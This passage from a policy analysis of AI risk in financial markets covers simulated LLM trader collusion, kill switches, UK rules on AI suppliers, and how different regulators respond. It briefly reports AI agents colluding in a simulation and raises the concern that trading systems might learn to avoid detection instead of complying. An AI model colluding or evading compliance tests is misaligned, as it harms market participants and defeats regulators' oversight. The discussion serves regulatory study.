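Collusion is different from herding, and it did not cause a crash in the simulation. But it made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price. A forced sale would do more damage in such a market. The result partly supports Breeden's worry about what profit-seeking models might learn, but not the specific fear that they would deliberately make a crisis worse.

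### What the experiments leave out

Hansen and Lee stress that they were not trying to build a realistic market. Their experiment leaves out the part of a sell-off that worries Breeden most. The traders handled one unit of one asset and did not borrow, so losses could never force them to sell. The market maker always offered to trade at its best estimate of the asset's value, but in a real crisis buyers may disappear, which often turns heavy selling into a collapse.

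The models are also old. Anthropic, Meta and Amazon released them in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may reason better about what other traders know, which could make them more likely to herd, since the older models avoided herding partly because they overlooked useful information.

Market data cannot yet settle the question either. Traders who all sell after the same bad news may look as if they are copying each other, and AI may still be making too few trading decisions for its effect to be visible. Hall cited a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was widespread among them, but they mostly used simple statistical methods rather than neural networks, the kind of model Val and Flo would use. They applied these methods to data such as recent price movements and the balance of buy and sell orders. The FSB found a few hedge funds that claimed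 to base their strategies entirely on AI, but it had little information about those strategies.

The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will put language models in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, how the models behave under stress and whether changes to their design would help. The project had no results at its launch in June 2026. It should test Gensler's concern more directly than the Federal Reserve experiment did, particularly if some of the simulated managers share a model and others do not.

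### Halting a market or switching off a trader

Breeden compared the market-wide limit on trading that she raised in Sintra to a circuit breaker, which pauses trading, or a kill switch, which shuts down an automated system. Hall wanted trading algorithms to have kill switches and managers who are responsible for what the algorithms do. The FSB thought circuit breakers could help, but warned in 2024 that many firms using their kill switches at once could deepen a crisis.

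Breeden's proposal and the FSB's warning are compatible, because a coordinated halt stops buyers and sellers together, whereas firms withdrawing at the same time can leave sellers without buyers. Suppose a pension fund has to sell £40 million of a bond, and ten trading firms are each ready to buy £10 million. The fund can normally sell easily, but if eight of the firms switch off their systems, only £20 million of demand remains, and the fund has to cut its price to find other buyers. The lower price may then lead more firms to sell or switch off.

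In a market-wide halt the pension fund cannot sell either, but prices cannot fall and set off more sales. Firms have time to find out whether a model is faulty, and buyers and sellers can return at the same time.

Trading halts can also lead investors who need cash to sell other assets in markets that are still open, and traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it starts. Many bonds and currencies trade directly between dealers and their clients, so no single exchange could stop all trading in them. Breeden did not say who would order a halt or what would trigger it.

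A trading pause is also more useful against panic than against accurate bad news. Hansen and Lee argue that circuit breakers can reduce herding in which investors follow a crowd against their own interests. They would do much less if investors were fleeing an insolvent bank, because the bank's losses would remain when trading resumed.

Other proposals aim to stop dangerous behaviour before it reaches a market. Hall suggested training trading systems to follow the regulators' rule book, then testing whether they comply or have only learned to avoid detection. Breeden wants to explore whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives as well as profit. Hall also called for tests in which many agents trade with one another. Regulators would need such tests to detect herding, since an agent that looks safe when tested alone may behave just like other firms' agents. But firms may be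 reluctant to hand over systems that they hope will give them an advantage over competitors.

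## Whether existing rules are enough

Regulators would need the power to impose Hall's tests and Breeden's trading halts. Most of the UK rules that apply to a bank's AI do not mention AI. They require the bank to look after its data, check its models, prepare for outages and make named managers answerable for the results. Breeden has defended this approach since 2024, but she has grown more doubtful that it will be enough.

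### The case for technology-agnostic rules

Breeden argued in Hong Kong that regulators who write technology-agnostic rules do not have to predict what engineers will build. For example, a requirement that a bank control its payments applies whether a clerk or an AI agent makes them. A rule written in 2020 for the machine learning that banks then used would probably not have covered agents.

Such rules also leave responsibility with the firm. A bank that buys a credit model must hold it to the same standard as one it built. If regulators approved particular models instead, banks might rely on the approval and neglect their own checks. Many would probably choose the same approved models, which would make herding more likely.

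A rule about AI also has to define AI, which is hard. Gradient boosting, the most common type of model in the Bank's 2024 survey, is close to ordinary statistics. A definition that included it might cover credit models that banks have used for years, but without it the definition would miss much of the AI in UK finance.

Regulators can still give advice about AI under general rules. The PRA's 2023 principles on model risk apply to all of a bank's quantitative models, but Breeden (2026) noted in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury also set out practical steps for firms to prepare for cyber attacks that use the most advanced AI models.

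Financial firms like the approach and have told the Bank that it does not stop them from using AI safely, though they are less able to judge whether it protects everyone else.

### From "not yet" to "may be needed"

In Hong Kong, Breeden had already listed several possible weaknesses in the existing rules. Senior managers at UK financial firms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas they run, but the guidance on those steps predates widespread autonomous decision-making. Most respondents to a 2022 discussion paper from the Bank and the FCA wanted practical guidance on this, though most were wary of making one manager specifically responsible for AI. Some also warned that the 2023 principles might not ensure that firms fully understand the models they buy.

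She also warned that if AI systems made decisions about customers for several years and those decisions then failed a legal challenge, many firms might owe compensation at the same time.

In 2024, Breeden had already expressed the doubt she repeated in Sintra, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous, evolving models". Her conclusion then was "not yet", whereas in Sintra she said that more sophisticated governance "may be needed". Her April letter to Parliament falls between the two, with the Bank keeping its approach under review and considering whether it needed further guardrails.

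The shift is modest, but more evidence now supports her doubts. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups. In the Bank's latest survey, 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, according to DIGIT. A firm that approves an agent and then stops watching it may not notice if the agent's behaviour changes.

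Breeden also said in Sintra that regulators now had to ask whether the financial system could observe and contain what AI models do, as well as whether firms could use them well. Better governance inside each firm would not be enough, because no firm can see how its agents will interact with those of other firms. In September, Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

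### The critical third parties regime

UK law already extends beyond financial firms to some of their suppliers. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many firms at once. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee the services it provides to financial firms. Parliament created the regime because a single bank can do little to check or improve the resilience of a cloud company that serves thousands of other customers.

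The UK's regime for critical third parties took a long time to have any effect. According to HM Treasury (2024), the FPC had watched cloud providers since 2018 and concluded in 2021 that relying on a few of them could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that the Treasury had still not designated any critical third parties that October, when a cloud outage affected many financial firms.

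The first four designations as critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is on the list because it supplies investment software to other institutions.

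The regulators can gather information from these companies, assess their resilience and make rules for them, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They oversee only the systemic services that each company provides to the financial sector. In the Bank's latest survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, so the first four designations probably cover most of that market.

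None of the nine designated firms mainly develops AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models as well as cloud services, but designation does not bring everything they sell under the regulators' oversight.

### Models that banks cannot inspect

Suppose a bank buys a model to assess mortgage applications. The supplier's service never goes down and nobody hacks it, but after an update the model starts rating risky borrowers as safe. The bank cannot find out why, because the supplier keeps the model's design and training data secret. Regulators might argue that a badly wrong model is a failed service, but Parliament designed the regime mainly for outages and other disruption.

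In Hong Kong, Breeden pointed out that the regime deals with failure or disruption at a supplier, while the bank remains responsible for checking that a bought model is sound. She thought this might be hard for the most complex models "without visibility over how the model is designed". The latest survey supports her concern. Wraight reported that about 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model risk principles to suppliers' models, the most common governance problem in the survey.

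That is why she suggested that some requirements might have to apply directly to model providers. She did not specify them, but they could include giving banks test results, warning banks before a model changes, or letting regulators examine the model.

Breeden's condition was heavy use of AI in trading or core risk assessment, and it is hard to tell how close UK finance is to meeting it. Outside suppliers now provide more than half of firms' high-materiality AI systems, but a system can matter a great deal to a business without being used to trade or assess risk.

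There are good arguments against regulating providers directly. AI developers sell the same models to hospitals, law firms and shops, so a financial regulator would set terms for a technology that the whole economy uses. Many developers are also based abroad. Disclosure is of limited use, because even the developers cannot fully explain their models' decisions.

Regulators could instead forbid banks to use a bought model for core decisions unless its supplier provides certain information. One bank has little bargaining power with a large AI company, but suppliers would find it harder to refuse if every UK bank had to ask for the same information. Some might refuse anyway, and UK banks could lose access to the best models.

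### The Treasury Committee and the Bank's reply

In a January 2026 report on AI, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait and see" approach, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. The committee is a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators.

The Treasury Committee noted that neither regulator ran AI-specific stress tests for cyber attacks or market shocks, and wanted them to start, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). It also wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance, including on how well senior managers should understand AI, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers, both by the end of 2026.

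Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April 2026 and rejected the "wait and see" description. The Bank's consortium with industry had a project on dependence on model providers. A task force of firms and authorities had written two cyber attack scenarios for firms to use in their own tests. The FPC had also asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

Breeden agreed with the committee that stress testing was valuable, and had suggested it herself in Hong Kong. In an ordinary stress test, a regulator invents a severe recession and banks calculate how much they would lose. A test of AI trading is harder to design because the losses depend on how the systems of many firms react to one another, and nobody has good data on that.

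The Bank's work on simulating AI traders could help with that. The Bank was also studying how AI might affect the economy and financial markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover the plausible outcomes. It was working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests as well. Breeden did not promise a dedicated AI stress test or give a date for one.

The committee's criticism was unfair to the Bank's research but fairer on rules. Most of what Breeden listed was monitoring, discussion or guidance, and she said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. Waiting to add rules is reasonable if she is right and regulators can act quickly when the situation changes. But Breeden expected risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and the slow start of the critical third parties regime is a reason to doubt that new powers would arrive in time.

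The authorities have since done part of what the committee wanted. The Treasury designated the big cloud companies well before the deadline, but it did not designate any specialist AI developer. *AI in financial services* (2026), which the FCA published in October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. These help managers see what the regulator likes, but they do not define exactly what counts as reasonable steps.

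Designating a specialist AI developer would also not solve the problem of models that banks cannot inspect. Breeden explained in her letter that an AI supplier could be designated if the failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. A supplier could be reliable and still refuse to show a bank how its model works.

### What officials elsewhere would do

Michelle Bowman, a governor of the US Federal Reserve who became its vice chair for supervision in 2025, is more reluctant than Breeden to add rules. In her November 2024 speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, she argued that regulators should be open to AI and check for gaps in existing rules before writing new ones. She worried that too much caution would stop banks from using technology that could help them.

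Her colleague Michael Barr was more worried about what AI might do to markets. In a February 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence: Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future*, he imagined profit-seeking AI agents converging on strategies that manipulate markets, which could feed bubbles and crashes. He also feared that competition would push all firms to adopt AI faster and shift some of the risk to lightly regulated ones. His scenarios are close to Breeden's, and like her he did not propose a detailed rule.

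In May 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) took a position close to Breeden's "not yet" in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, a special feature in its *Financial Stability Review*. Its economists recommended monitoring AI closely and introducing new regulation if market failures emerged that existing prudential rules could not deal with. In November 2025 the ECB's supervisory priorities for the next three years included paying closer attention to how banks use AI, particularly generative AI.

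Singapore has gone further in telling firms what it expects. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering agents as well as older kinds of AI. Firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI, judge how much harm each use could do and apply stronger controls to the riskier ones. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the authority, described the guidelines as proportionate and risk-based. They are more detailed than anything Breeden has proposed, but they are compatible with her approach because they let firms choose the technology.

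The FSB's 12 sound practices resemble Singapore's guidelines in content but have less force. The FSB offers them as a reference for firms, not as an international standard that its members should put into their own rules. A bank that ignored them would not break any FSB rule, although its national supervisor might still ask why.

### Gensler's attempt at a rule

Gensler tried to introduce a binding rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive data analytics, meaning software that forecasts or steers what investors do. The SEC proposed the rule in July 2023 by three votes to two.

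A share-trading app, for example, might detect that certain notifications make customers trade more often. The extra trading earns the app's owner money but may leave customers worse off. Under the proposal, the owner would have had to identify the conflict of interest and eliminate or neutralise its effect. Telling customers about it would not have been enough.

Critics objected that the definition of the technology was so broad it could cover spreadsheets and simple calculators. They also argued that brokers and advisers already had legal duties to their customers, and that the SEC was abandoning its usual reliance on disclosure. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, were among the critics. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, after Gensler had left and the commission had a new majority.

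The rule would not have prevented herding. If a thousand brokers had used the same model and it had recommended the same share to all their customers, those customers would have bought and sold together even if no broker had put its own interests first. Gensler's main proposal addressed a different problem from his best-known warning, so the proposal's failure is not evidence against the warning, though it does show how hard it is to define AI in a rule.

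### Judgement, mandate and law

Some of these differences are disagreements about the risk. Bowman and Barr work at the same institution under the same laws, so they differ mostly in judgement. So do the Bank and the Treasury Committee, which looked at the same regulators and disagreed about whether they were moving fast enough.

Officials also differ because they have different responsibilities. The SEC protects investors and oversees markets, so Gensler could act on a broker's conflict of interest more easily than on a danger spread across thousands of firms. Breeden said in Hong Kong that governments would decide how to manage AI's effects across the economy, and the Bank could not regulate every AI developer by itself.

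The law matters most for suppliers. The European Union's AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, including giving technical information to companies that build products on them. These duties are close to what Breeden suggested, but they apply across the economy and are not designed for financial stability. Because EU law already covers more, an ECB official can ask for less new regulation than Breeden without being less worried.

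The EU has a counterpart to the critical third parties regime, and its authorities designated 19 technology suppliers in November 2025, eight months before the UK designated its first four. US bank regulators need no such designation to examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks.

Suppliers that work in several countries may face overlapping demands from these authorities. When the Treasury designated Bloomberg, the company's European director said that "a coherent global approach will be key", according to Wraight. The FSB can encourage its members to coordinate their oversight, but the members would have to set any binding requirements themselves.
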